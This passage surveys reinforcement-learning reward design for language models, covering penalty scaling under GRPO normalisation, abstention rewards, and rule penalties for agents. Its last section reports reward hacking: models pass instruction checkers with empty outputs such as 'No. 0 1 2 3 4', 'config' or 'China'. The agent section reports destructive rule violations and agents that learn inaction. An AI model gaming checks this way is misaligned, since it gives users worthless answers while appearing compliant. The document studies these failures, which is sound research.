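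The penalty $L$ affects the advantages only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. A group with only abstentions and wrong answers has two reward values, so a penalty of 0.1 encourages abstention exactly as much as a penalty of 10. $L$ also has no effect in groups with only right and wrong answers. Suppose a model abstains in 2% of its responses and gets half of the rest right. Only about 15% of groups of eight then contain all three outcomes, compared with 56% if it abstains in 10%. If a model never abstains during sampling, the update has no abstentions to reinforce.

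The same analysis applies to any three ranked outcomes. Branch-and-Rethink's rewards of 0 for a correct verdict, −10 for a wrong one and −100 for malformed output are equivalent to 1, 0 and −9. In a group with four correct verdicts, three wrong ones and one malformed output, GRPO would give them advantages of +0.51, +0.20 and −2.62 respectively. A single malformed response would be enough to make the update favour wrong verdicts.

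### Making the size count with two values

With a two-valued reward, a designer can make the size of a penalty matter by not dividing the advantages by the standard deviation. The advantages are then $(1-p)(a-b)$ for a success and $-p(a-b)$ for a failure. Changing the rewards from 1 and 0 to 1 and −3 makes both four times as large. Their ratio stays the same, but the prompt counts four times as much relative to other prompts and to any KL penalty. If every prompt uses the larger penalty, much of the effect disappears, because Adam, the usual optimiser, rescales its steps according to the recent size of the gradients.

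In *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026) use reward size to direct training towards hard prompts. They prove that, with a KL penalty, maximising the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is equivalent to multiplying the reward for a correct answer by $k(1-p^*)^{k-1}$, where $p^*$ is the optimal model's success rate on that prompt. For $k=4$, the multiplier is about 2 when $p^*$ is 20% and 0.004 when it is 90%. GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards would cancel this multiplier, because the multiplier only rescales a binary reward.

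If the algorithm skips centring (subtracting the mean) and uses the rewards 1 and −3 directly as advantages, each failure has three times the weight of each success. A group containing only failures also still produces an update.

The designer can also weight successes and failures separately after subtracting the group mean. Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let Gains FADE*, divide only the negative advantages by a number $\delta$. Setting $\delta$ to 0.5 doubles the weight of each failure at any pass rate.

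### Why reweighting leaves the average update nearly unchanged

These changes can have less effect than they seem to. Suppose an answer to the jar question can begin with "The" (probability 0.90), another capitalised word (0.02) or "the" (0.08), and only "the" passes. The model computes these probabilities from a score for each token, called a logit. An update that reinforces a sampled token raises its logit in proportion to 1 minus its probability. The update also lowers every other token's logit in proportion to that other token's probability. Penalising a sampled token does the reverse.

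If training uses only successes, with an advantage of +1, each success raises the logit of "the" by 0.92 units. Successes make up 8% of rollouts, so the average increase per rollout is 0.0736 units. If training uses only failures, with an advantage of −1, each failure raises the logit by 0.08 units. Failures make up 92% of rollouts, so the average increase is the same.

The match is exact because the probabilities of success and failure always sum to 1, so raising one lowers the other by the same amount. Decugis and colleagues use this identity to compare about 25 ways of computing advantages. Averaged over many rollouts from the current model, changing the weight on failures affects only how much each prompt counts. Bay and Yearick likewise conclude that the choice of baseline, the value subtracted from each reward, does not change what GRPO optimises, but dividing by the standard deviation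 does.

Real training departs from this average in several ways. Groups are small, so in the example 72% of groups of four contain no success. Adam does not take plain gradient steps. Many systems also make several updates with the same rollouts, so the later updates use responses from a slightly older model. The experiments below differ mainly in these respects.

### Learning from groups in which every rollout fails

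In *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B on GSM8K with groups of four responses. They logged 800 groups in one run, and 69% produced no gradient because every response in the group received the same reward. Of all 800 groups, 55% had only failing responses and 14.5% had only passing ones.

A calculation from the average pass rate of about 25% would predict that only 32% of groups of four are unanimous. This prediction is too low because problems differ in difficulty. If a model always solved half of the problems and never solved the other half, its average pass rate would be 50% and the formula would predict that 12.5% of groups are unanimous, but every group would be unanimous.

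Nie and colleagues replaced GRPO's advantage with $A=2r-1$, which is +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, regardless of the other samples in the group. They prove that updates from groups in which every sample fails then increase, on average, the chance that at least one of the group's samples succeeds. Lowering the probability of the sampled failures leaves more probability for other answers, including the correct ones. The table shows accuracy on the full test set after 200 steps. The untrained model scored 25.5%.

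| Group size | GRPO's advantage | $2r-1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28.4% | 73.8% |
| 8 | 81.7% | 85.8% |

The much smaller gap at group size 8 fits their explanation, since larger groups are less often unanimous. But the 45-point gap at size 4 probably overstates how much mathematics the model learned. The untrained model got 81.4% right on a single attempt in a separate test of 200 questions, with sampled answers of up to 512 tokens. After training with groups of four, the scores were 85.3% with GRPO's advantage and 93.2% with $2r-1$. The untrained model scored only 25.5% on the first test, though its questions came from the same dataset, so it probably lost most of its marks there to the answer format or the length limit. Much of the gain may therefore come from learning to put the answer where the checker reads it.

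The result also did not hold on harder problems. On MATH-500, models trained with groups of eight averaged 29.3% using $2r-1$ and 32.3% using GRPO's advantage. The three runs with $2r-1$ ranged from 21.4% to 43.4%. Nie and colleagues did not compare their method with *DAPO*'s filter for unanimous groups.

One method in *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis, 2026) divides the centred reward by the pass rate $p$, so a success gets $(1-p)/p$ and a failure always gets −1, even when the whole group fails. Training a 3-billion-parameter base model on arithmetic puzzles with this method, in groups of 16, raised its accuracy from about 2.5% to 80%, compared with 74% under GRPO. The method also helped a Llama base model on GSM8K but made no notable difference for two models that had already learned to reason through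 supervised training.

Both papers suggest that changing the advantage helps most when pass rates are low, but there is a lower limit. A 2-billion-parameter model that Nie and colleagues trained stayed at 17.4%. If a model has almost no chance of producing a right answer, lowering the probability of some failures mostly raises the probability of others. Heckel and colleagues' method also gives more weight to groups with one or two successes, so their gain may not come from the all-fail groups.

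### Training on successes or failures alone

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 mathematics problems using either only its correct responses, with a reward of +1, or only its wrong ones, with a reward of −1. They had to switch off normalisation for these runs because it would have turned identical rewards into zeros. Another method, Weighted-REINFORCE, used both kinds of response but gave correct ones a tenth of the weight of wrong ones. *AGPO* (2026) describes this as rewards of $+\lambda$ and −1, with $\lambda=0.1$ here. The table gives the percentage of problems solved in one attempt and in at least one of 256 attempts.

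| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Successes only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Failures only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| Both, successes at 0.1 | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

Training on failures alone came close to GRPO on a single attempt and did better over 256 attempts. After training on successes alone, the model solved fewer MATH problems over many attempts than it had before training. According to Zhu and colleagues, this happens because reinforcing a sampled response takes probability from every alternative, including other correct solutions, while penalising a response shifts probability to the alternatives, with more going to those that were already likely. In the lowercase example, most of the probability taken from "The" would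 go to "the".

The AIME differences are small, given that each of the test's 30 problems is worth 3.3 points. The choice of model is a more serious limitation, because even random rewards greatly improve this model's MATH-500 accuracy. A gain of 12.5 points on MATH is therefore weak evidence that failures are informative. A second model, Qwen3-4B, also improved when trained on failures alone, but it comes from the same developer. Zhu and colleagues report that accuracy declined when they continued failure-only training for hundreds of steps, and that Weighted-REINFORCE did not have this problem.

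Decugis and colleagues, who trained models of 7 to 35 billion parameters, offer an explanation for such a decline. Adam takes steps of similar size for tokens with very different gradients. So if the negative advantages outweigh the positive ones, Adam raises all the unsampled tokens by about the same amount, including ones that make no sense in context. In their runs, extra weight on failures made the model's output more random, and too much of it made the 7-billion-parameter model lose what it had learned from supervised training. Extra weight on successes made the output less random and eventually repetitive.

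Decugis and colleagues also question Zhu and colleagues' view that high entropy is a sign that a model can find varied solutions. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible tokens, and in Decugis and colleagues' runs, higher entropy went with less varied output. They found that success over many attempts depended mainly on how much weight hard problems received. Training on failures alone also changes that weight, because problems the model rarely solves supply most of the failures. They advise starting with equal weight on successes and failures, and adding weight to failures only if entropy collapses. They used $\delta$ of 0.3 or 0.5 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.8 for a 32-billion-parameter one, much milder than the tenfold weighting in Weighted-REINFORCE.

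### Penalising the failures of an older model

*Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues, 2025) recommends the opposite adjustment, putting less weight on failures. It studies off-policy training, in which rollouts come from an older version of the model. Large systems often work this way because waiting for fresh rollouts leaves processors idle. The method's advantage is $r-V$, where $V$ is an adjustable baseline. Lowering $V$ shifts weight from failures to successes.

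The baseline $V$ changes the average direction of training when rollouts are old, but not when they are fresh. Arnal and colleagues calculate the final probabilities for a simplified model that chooses from a fixed list of responses. Suppose the old model gives two correct responses probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3 and a wrong one 0.2, so that its average reward is 0.8. By their formula, the less common correct response ends with a probability of 0.375 if $V=0$, 0.2 if $V=0.7$ and zero if $V=0.75$. Raising $V$ to penalize failures more can therefore eliminate a correct response. Once $V$ reaches the old model's average reward, training generally ends with a single response.

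They then trained Llama 3.1 8B on MATH with rewards of 1 and −1, groups of eight, and rollouts from a copy of the model that they updated only every 250 steps. All seven runs collapsed when the baseline was the group mean. Lowering the baseline by 0.1 made training stable, but lowering it much further slowed learning.

The lower baseline amounts to adding some imitation of the old model, as *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) and *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) both point out. If $\bar r$ is the group mean and $\beta$ the amount subtracted from it, the training loss for a response is

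$$-(r-\bar r+\beta)\log\pi_\theta = -(r-\bar r)\log\pi_\theta-\beta\log\pi_\theta$$

The last term is the ordinary supervised training loss on the response, whether the response is right or wrong. When every response in a group fails, Arnal and colleagues' method therefore gives each one +0.1, whereas Nie and colleagues' gives each −1.

The age of the rollouts explains much of this disagreement. A penalty on fresh rollouts stops acting once the model stops making the mistake, because new rollouts don't contain it. If the rollouts are 250 steps old, the update keeps lowering the probability of responses that the current model has already stopped giving. *ASymPO* (2026) describes a related problem in systems that sample and train at the same time, where the positive and negative parts of the loss no longer balance even though the advantages still sum to zero.

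A later comparison modestly supports the lower baseline. In *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026), Asymmetric REINFORCE averaged 48.4 on seven mathematics benchmarks, against 46.4 for GRPO. It scored higher on four benchmarks but lower on the three from the AMC and AIME competitions.

### Correct text inside failed responses

A penalty also applies to the parts of a failed response that were correct. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of this in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*. They made a single GRPO update on one question, recorded how much the probability of its correct responses changed, and then reset the model. For many questions the probability barely rose, and for some it fell. When they ignored the negative advantages, it usually rose much more.

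The effect was strongest when the failed responses resembled the correct ones. Some were almost right, and others had the right answer in the wrong format. The second kind of failure is common when a reward requires both compliance and correctness, as it does for the jar question.

Training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on positive advantages alone, which removes the penalties altogether, lowered its average across mathematics benchmarks by 1.3% compared with GRPO. Deng and colleagues instead reduced the penalty on the tokens in failed responses whose penalties most lowered the probability of correct responses. This improved on GRPO for models from 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. Their result agrees with Zhu and colleagues' finding that failures are useful, but suggests penalizing the mistake rather than the whole response.

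Centring rewards on the group mean partly protects a correct calculation from being penalised for a later formatting error. Centred advantages sum to zero, so if every response in a group begins with the same calculation, the pushes on that calculation cancel. With $A=2r-1$, the advantages need not sum to zero. If four responses all calculate 107 correctly and then all write a capital "T", each gets −1, and the update pushes against the calculation four times. The damage is small where the model is nearly certain of each token, because the push on a sampled token shrinks as its probability approaches 1. Applying $2r-1$ to correctness and compliance separately and adding the results would avoid the problem, because each response would get +1 for its calculation and −1 for its capital letter, for a total of 0.

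## What asymmetric penalties teach the model

Under an ordinary correctness reward, "I don't know" earns no more than a wrong answer, so training can discourage abstention but never encourage it.

### How correctness rewards remove abstention

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B Instruct once with a binary reward and once with a ternary reward. All runs used GRPO on CRAG, a set of factual questions, with a prompt that allowed "I don't know", so the comparison isolates the reward. The binary reward was +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, which GRPO treats the same as 1 and 0. The ternary reward was +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer.

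The table gives percentages averaged over CRAG and three other question sets, with and without retrieved documents in the prompt. The last column is 100 minus the percentages of right and wrong answers.

| Model | Training | Right | Wrong | Abstains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, with documents | None | 37.7 | 54.1 | 8.2 |
| | Binary | 52.2 | 47.7 | 0.1 |
| | Ternary | 44.4 | 18.8 | 36.8 |
| Llama, no documents | None | 32.1 | 53.1 | 14.8 |
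| | Binary | 36.7 | 63.3 | 0.0 |
| | Ternary | 31.0 | 20.5 | 48.5 |
| Qwen, with documents | None | 38.6 | 46.5 | 14.9 |
| | Binary | 47.9 | 50.1 | 2.0 |
| | Ternary | 37.6 | 14.6 | 47.8 |
| Qwen, no documents | None | 22.7 | 61.4 | 15.9 |
| | Binary | 28.6 | 70.6 | 0.8 |
| | Ternary | 18.6 | 12.9 | 68.5 |

The binary reward cut abstention to 2% or less in all four cases. It also raised accuracy in all four, but in three of them the trained model gave more wrong answers than the untrained model, because it guessed on questions it had previously declined to answer.

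The paper's headline result is that training with the ternary reward reduced Llama's wrong answers on CRAG from 43.5% to 19.4%. Training with the binary reward reduced them to 39.5%, so the change from binary to ternary accounts for about 20 of the 24 points. That change also lowered accuracy by 3.7 points.

The loss of right answers was larger over all four question sets. With documents, the ternary Llama model gave 28.9 percentage points fewer wrong answers than the binary one and 7.8 points fewer right ones. Abstaining on a random 36.8% of the questions would have reduced right answers by about 19 points, so its abstentions were clearly selective.

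### Questions the model can and cannot answer

The difference is largest on questions the model can't answer. Wei and colleagues selected CRAG questions that almost none of their methods answered correctly. The ternary model abstained on 84.5% of them and was wrong on 15.5%, while the binary model was wrong on nearly all.

The training records show a similar split. The share of abstentions rose during training in groups that contained only wrong answers and abstentions, and fell in groups that also contained a right answer. With these rewards, an abstention's advantage is negative only if right answers outnumber wrong ones, so Wei and colleagues oversimplify when they describe every group with a right answer as discouraging abstention.

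The ternary reward therefore also teaches the model to decline questions that it sometimes gets right. On MuSiQue, the hardest of the four sets, Llama's accuracy with documents was 26.1% after binary training and 15.0% after ternary training. This large drop is expected under this reward, because a penalty of 1 makes answering worthwhile only when the model is more than 50% confident.

Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining while keeping +1 and −1 for right and wrong answers. As the previous section showed, this amounts to testing different penalties $L$ for a wrong answer. The results are for Llama on CRAG with documents.

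| Reward for abstaining | Equivalent $L$ | Break-even confidence | Right | Wrong | Abstains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1/3 | 25% | 57.7 | 26.9 | 15.4 |
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 75% | 50.5 | 15.8 | 33.7 |

The model moved in the expected direction each time. Wei and colleagues conclude that the neutral reward is best, but their score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, which matches the neutral reward exactly. If a wrong answer subtracts three times as much as a right one adds, the scores become −23.0, −1.6 and 3.1, and the model trained with 0.5 scores highest.

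They also tried to work out in advance which questions the model couldn't answer. They sampled 256 responses to each training question, marked the questions the model never answered correctly, and gave +1 for abstaining on them. This reduced wrong answers under the binary reward from 47.7% to 38.3% on average, but made no difference under the ternary reward. They attribute this to the labels staying fixed while the model's knowledge changes during training.

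Verifier errors are more dangerous when the reward makes abstaining a safe option. When Wei and colleagues replaced their language model judge with a simple rule-based check, the trained model abstained on about 96% of CRAG questions and got none right. The likely cause is that the check rejected correct answers. If a verifier rejects a fraction $b$ of right answers and accepts no wrong ones, an answer with probability $q$ of being right passes with probability $q(1-b)$. At $L=1$, answering is worthwhile only if this probability exceeds 0.5. Once the verifier rejects half of the right answers, answering is never worthwhile, however confident the model is.

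### Raising the penalty

*Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) trained a separate model for each of several penalties, using the same three outcomes. Its main test used Qwen3-1.7B on logic puzzles in which some characters always tell the truth and others always lie. It used Dr. GRPO, a GRPO variant that omits division by the standard deviation, so the size of the penalty also affected groups with only two outcomes.

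With no penalty for wrong answers, the model almost never abstained and got about 15% of puzzles wrong. Penalties of 1, 2 and 5 cut wrong answers to about 3% or less. Models trained with these penalties abstained on 5% to 10% of easy puzzles and 60% to 95% of hard ones. With a penalty of 20, the model abstained on every puzzle.

The model trained with a penalty of 10 almost stopped answering too. By about step 80 it was abstaining on 97% of even the easy puzzles, but by step 300 that had dropped to 10%. Early in training a model makes many mistakes, and at 50% accuracy a penalty of 10 gives answering an expected reward of −4.5. Abstaining is the better choice until accuracy passes 91%. If the model then stops answering altogether, all responses in each group get the same reward and it can't learn to answer again. This probably explains why the run with a penalty of 20 never recovered.

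These runs differed in little besides the penalty. The deduction for malformed output was half the penalty, so it rose as the penalty did, and the run without a penalty needed slightly different settings to keep its output well formed.

A second experiment trained Qwen3.5-4B on the harder problems in MATH. With no penalty, 88.6% of its answers were right and 11.4% wrong. A penalty of 1 reduced these to 87.6% and 6.25%, a good trade of one point of right answers for about five points of wrong ones. A penalty of 10 reduced them to about 63% and 2.75%. Going from 1 to 10 therefore lost about seven right answers for each wrong one avoided, which makes sense only where errors are that harmful. Mohamadi and colleagues chose which checkpoints to report by the reward they earned on the same validation problems, so the figures may be slightly too favorable.

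### Stating the penalty in the prompt

Each of those models has a fixed tolerance for risk. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue for telling the model the penalty for a wrong answer instead. They note that under binary grading a guess has some chance of scoring and "I don't know" has none, so abstaining is a losing choice however unsure the model is. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined were graded this way, including IFEval.

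"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes adding a sentence to each question that tells the model to answer only if it is more than $t$ confident, because a mistake loses $t/(1-t)$ points, a right answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. Stating the penalty in the prompt lets one model adjust to it and be best under every penalty. When the penalty is hidden, a cautious model scores best under some penalties and a bold one under others, so no single model is best under all of them unless it is always right. Stating the penalty also makes the grading fair even when the chosen threshold is arbitrary.

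Kalai and colleagues made this proposal mainly for benchmarks and did not train a model on it. Later experiments show that telling a model the penalty does little by itself. Mohamadi and colleagues told 11 then-leading models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, that they would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a wrong answer. The models typically abstained on fewer than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong. With a penalty of 100, a model that answers everything and is wrong 10% of the time averages −9.1 points per question, while one that always abstains averages 0. Mohamadi and colleagues attribute the models' behavior to training that rewards any answer over none, and cite several earlier studies in which such training reduced abstention. They did not compare the same models before and after reinforcement learning, so their own test can't confirm the cause.

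Training with the penalty in the prompt also gave poor results at first. Mohamadi and colleagues trained one model on MATH, with each prompt stating a penalty drawn at random from 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10. The model's abstention rate rose by only 8 points from the lowest penalty to the highest, compared with 34 points across the separately trained models. A model trained with a fixed penalty of 3.6, the average of the five, did slightly better. Mohamadi and colleagues suggest that the model treated the changing penalty partly as noise and learned to respond to its average.

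*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces a similar failure to GRPO's normalisation. The paper tested an earlier method, Explicit Risk Thresholding, which states a target $p$ in the prompt and penalises a wrong answer by $p/(1-p)$. Throughout training, the model abstained at almost the same rate for targets of 10%, 50% and 90%. Most groups contained only one or two different rewards, and in those groups dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the penalty. Groups with all three outcomes (correct, wrong and abstained) were rare and became rarer.

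Their own method, RLEC, subtracts the group mean but does not divide by the standard deviation. A few prompts with high targets can then dominate the update, because the penalty is 9 at a target of 90% and 99 at a target of 99%. RLEC therefore multiplies all three rewards by $(1-p)^b$, which leaves the break-even confidence at the target $p$.

| Target $p$ | Right, $b=0$ | Wrong, $b=0$ | Right, $b=1$ | Wrong, $b=1$ |
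|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | −0.11 | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| 50% | 1 | −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 90% | 1 | −9 | 0.1 | −0.9 |

With $b=1$, right and wrong answers are always exactly 1 apart, so a group without abstentions produces the same update at every target. The model can learn what the target means only from groups that contain abstentions, and even there the signal is weaker, because the gap between abstaining and being wrong ranges from 0.1 to 0.9, compared with 0.11 to 9 when $b=0$. RLEC raises $b$ from 0 to 1 during training to give the model the strong signal early and stable updates later.

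He and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 30,000 mathematics and general-knowledge questions and tested it on eight benchmarks. As the target in the prompt rose from 10% to 90%, abstention rose from about 19% to 49%, and accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. The target hardly changed the behavior of models trained with a plain correctness reward, with Explicit Risk Thresholding or with TruthRL's reward, which is unsurprising for TruthRL because its penalty is fixed.

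The most important difference between RLEC and the earlier method is that RLEC doesn't divide by the standard deviation. When He and colleagues restored the division in an ablation and changed nothing else, the abstention curves for the three targets nearly overlapped again. Fixing $b$ at 1 had much the same effect, and fixing it at 0 separated the curves early but made abstention swing sharply during training. Scores on the final benchmarks varied much less with $b$ than these curves suggest.

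Learning this behaviour only slightly reduced the model's ability. With a target of 0, which tells the model to answer everything, its accuracy was 57.4%, compared with 58.2% after ordinary correctness training. But the model could adjust to a target without reaching it. At a target of 90%, its accuracy was 81%. On SimpleQA-Verified, which tests recall of obscure facts, accuracy fell short of the target by 38 points on average, compared with 39 points for the model trained only for correctness. The penalty taught the model to abstain more often on that test, but not to recognise which of its answers were right.

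### A penalty for wrong answers with no way to abstain

In *GRPO-LEAD*, Zhang and Zuo (2025) lowered the reward for a wrong mathematical answer from 0 to −1 to discourage guessing. They point out that if a right answer earns 1, the expected reward is positive only when the answer is more likely right than wrong. This threshold would matter if the model could decline to answer and receive 0, as in TruthRL. In GRPO-LEAD every response is either right or wrong, so even a poor guess is still the model's best option. If 1 and −1 were the only reward values, GRPO would cancel the change completely.

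The reward takes more than two values because GRPO-LEAD also favors short solutions. A right answer gets a reward of $e^{-0.05z}$, where $z$ is how many standard deviations its length lies above the average right answer in the group. Suppose four of eight rollouts are wrong, two are right and one standard deviation shorter than average, and two are right and one standard deviation longer. The short right answers get 1.05 and the long ones get 0.95. If wrong answers get 0, the right answers' advantages are +1.10 and +0.90. If wrong answers get −1, those advantages are +1.05 and +0.95. The penalty halves the preference for short solutions and changes little else.

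Zhang and Zuo's ablation on a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model fits this reading. They added one component at a time, with the penalty last.

| Training | AIME 2024 | Tokens | AIME 2025 | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.1% | 6,990 | 29.2% | 7,113 |
| Length reward | 43.8% | 5,275 | 30.8% | 5,210 |
| Also more weight on hard problems | 45.8% | 5,323 | 32.5% | 5,437 |
| Also −1 for wrong answers | 47.0% | 6,104 | 34.5% | 6,308 |

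The penalty raised accuracy by 1.2 and 2.0 points and made solutions about 15% longer. Zhang and Zuo attribute the extra length to a more careful model, but a weaker length reward would have the same effect. A run with half the length coefficient and no penalty would have distinguished the two explanations. The gains are small for tests of 30 problems each, and Zhang and Zuo did not test the penalty by itself or search for the best settings. They added the penalty partly because a binary reward reduced the number of questions the model got right on every attempt, but they don't report that number in the ablation.

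### Penalising forbidden actions

Penalties can also apply to individual steps. An agent, a model that acts through commands or tool calls, may break a rule while completing its task, for example by deleting files it should have kept. A reward for the outcome can't discourage this, because the task can succeed whether or not the agent follows the rule.

*RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) adds a rule engine, a program that checks each action and the state before it. A forbidden action gets a penalty, applied only to that action's tokens, and an action that meets a requirement, such as checking a precondition, gets a credit. The method keeps the usual outcome reward. It normalises that reward and the action penalties and credits separately before adding them, much as GDPO does with its rewards.

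The penalty provides a training signal even in groups where every rollout fails. If four attempts to fix a bug all fail but one also runs a destructive command, all four get the same outcome reward, but the penalty lowers the total reward for the attempt that ran the command.

On TerminalBench, a benchmark of tasks carried out with shell commands, Li and Shi trained Qwen3-4B with five random seeds. Violations averaged 0.66 per episode with their method and 3.71 with the outcome reward alone. Their method did not make the agent passive, since it took about 13 productive actions per episode instead of 4. Task success was 9.7% with their method and 12.2% with the outcome reward alone, a difference well within the variation between seeds. Both rates are so low, however, that they are weak evidence about whether obeying the rules reduces a capable agent's success. Simpler tasks in system administration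 and customer service give better evidence, because violations fell to near zero while success stayed high, with models from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters.

These comparisons change more than the penalty. The full method also uses the credits, a few scripted demonstrations of compliant behaviour and separate normalisation, and it gradually removes the penalties and credits once the agent complies. When Li and Shi kept the penalty but left out the credits and demonstrations, training no longer reliably produced agents that both succeeded and obeyed the rules.

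### Why doing nothing is the cheapest way to avoid penalties

Suppose each command has a 5% chance of breaking a rule and each violation carries a penalty of 1. An agent that issues 20 commands loses 1 point on average, while an agent that issues none loses nothing. An outcome reward of 1 offsets this loss only if the agent is almost certain to succeed. Early in training it rarely succeeds, so in most groups only the penalties vary, and the rollouts with the fewest commands tend to get the highest advantages. Li and Shi call this the inaction trap. It is the same failure as universal abstention on the logic puzzles. A compliance penalty could cause it too, because an empty response satisfies a rule against capital letters.

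Li and Shi trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model to prove theorems in Lean, a language in which a program checks each step of a proof. When they penalized steps that caused errors and gave no other reward, success fell to nearly zero on all three seeds. When they added a credit for progress, one seed reached 100%, but the other two still collapsed. Rewards without any penalty kept working on every seed. They did not test the penalty with only an outcome reward, so the results show that a penalty fails alone but not how much outcome reward is enough to prevent the failure.

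They draw four rules for designing penalties from these and other experiments. One is to penalise specific bad actions and never a lack of progress, because an agent can avoid unproductive steps by taking none. Another is to keep the outcome reward as the agent's main reason to act and use the penalty only to shape how it acts.

Their next rule is to pair each penalty with a credit for the compliant alternative. A penalty lowers the probability of a bad action without indicating which of the many other actions should replace it. Removing the credit made learning slower and less stable.

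The remaining rule is that the agent must be able to discover the compliant behaviour and must not be able to fake it. In one task, writing to a protected file silently failed unless the agent had first read an access file and requested permission. The agent never tried this, so it never received the reward for it, and every method that relied on rewards alone ended with zero success. A single scripted demonstration raised success to 100%.

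To guard against faking, Li and Shi recommend a fixed rule over a model's judgment. They compared a rule-based penalty with one based on the agent's own assessment of its actions. The self-assessment caught every violation but also flagged some innocent actions. Violations averaged 0.38 per episode with the rule and 0.94 with the self-assessment. Task success was zero with the self-assessment and averaged 0.33 with the rule, with a standard deviation of 0.47 over three seeds. One complete success and two complete failures would give exactly the rule's figures, so Li and Shi's claim that the rule was decisive on every seed can't be true of task success.

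Even a precise rule can do harm if it has little to do with the task. In simulated airline customer service, an agent trained with a general rule to confirm before making changes stopped making the risky calls altogether, and its reward collapsed. Rules taken from the airline's own policy avoided the collapse, but the agent still did no better on average than one trained on the outcome alone. Most of the difficulty was in working out which permitted change the customer wanted, which rules about forbidden actions don't address.

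## Passing the check without answering the request

DeepSeek V4 Pro received a request with one added instruction to include exactly five numbers, and it replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4". The verifier counted five numbers and passed the reply. Three language models rated how well the reply answered the request, and their scores averaged 2.00 out of 10. Without the instruction, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote a full explanation and scored 9.33. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) describe the case in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*.

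The verifier applied its rule correctly, but the rule covers only the count, so any text with exactly five numbers passes. Short answers are also more likely to pass, because any sentence of explanation can include a date or a quantity, and one extra number breaks the rule. If each sentence has a 5% chance of adding a stray number, a ten-sentence answer passes about 60% of the time and a one-sentence answer 95%. Training on that check would favour short answers even though the request didn't ask for them.

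The jar question is partly protected because its correctness check rejects any response that doesn't give 107. Most instruction-following prompts have no such check, so the reward often depends only on compliance.

### High compliance and low quality in released models

Yoon and colleagues measured constraint satisfaction and response quality for a set of frontier models on IFBench. Constraint satisfaction is the percentage of prompts on which the response passes the loose check. Response quality is the average rating, from 1 to 10, that GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave for how well the response answers the request. Models with higher constraint satisfaction tended to have lower quality. The models they retested answered the requests well without the checkable instructions, so weak general ability doesn't explain the pattern. Adding the instructions lowered quality for all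 the retested models, with the largest drops in those with the highest constraint satisfaction. Artificial Analysis ranks models on instruction following by constraint satisfaction alone, so its ranking doesn't reflect the drop in quality.

Some of that loss is unavoidable when a response follows the constraint. Pyatkin and colleagues give the example of a one-sentence summary in which each word must start with the next letter of the alphabet. Even the best such summary will be worse than an unrestricted one. The ratings measure how well the response answers the request alone, so they make little allowance for this. A correlation between compliance and low quality therefore doesn't prove reward hacking.

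OLMo 3 allows a closer comparison because its developers published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. In all three pairs that Yoon and colleagues tested, the later checkpoint's responses satisfied more constraints and were lower in quality. But the reinforcement learning also covered other tasks, so the compliance reward may not be the only cause.

### Training on the compliance check alone

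To isolate the effect of the reward, Yoon and colleagues trained five models with IF-RLVR, using the fraction of instructions obeyed as the reward. The models were Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, each with and without reasoning, and the DPO checkpoint of Tülu 3 8B. The training data had 95,373 prompts, each with one to five checkable instructions. Average constraint satisfaction on IFBench rose from 26.98 to 44.93, but quality, now rated by GPT-5.6 Sol alone, fell in all five models, and its average dropped from 4.51 to 2.96.

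Quality fell by more than obeying the instructions can explain. On prompts where a model passed the check both before and after training, quality still fell by an average of 1.26 points, compared with 2.05 points on prompts where training turned a failure into a pass. In one case where Qwen3-1.7B passed both times, the request was to explain a Python function without repeating any word more than five times. Before training, the model gave a short explanation that scored 7. After training, its entire response was "config", which scored 1.

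Response quality fell most for instructions about individual words, which the untrained models had failed most often. Constraint satisfaction also rose most on these instructions, and responses became much shorter.

*LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) reports the same collapse in Qwen2.5-7B trained on IFTrain, the instruction training set that Pyatkin and colleagues released. By step 180 the reward had levelled off at its maximum, and the median response to held-out prompts had shrunk from 114 words to 28.5. By step 390 the median was 18 words. When asked for a chapter of an alternate history of China's 1911 revolution with no word repeated more than four times, the model answered "China" and received full reward.

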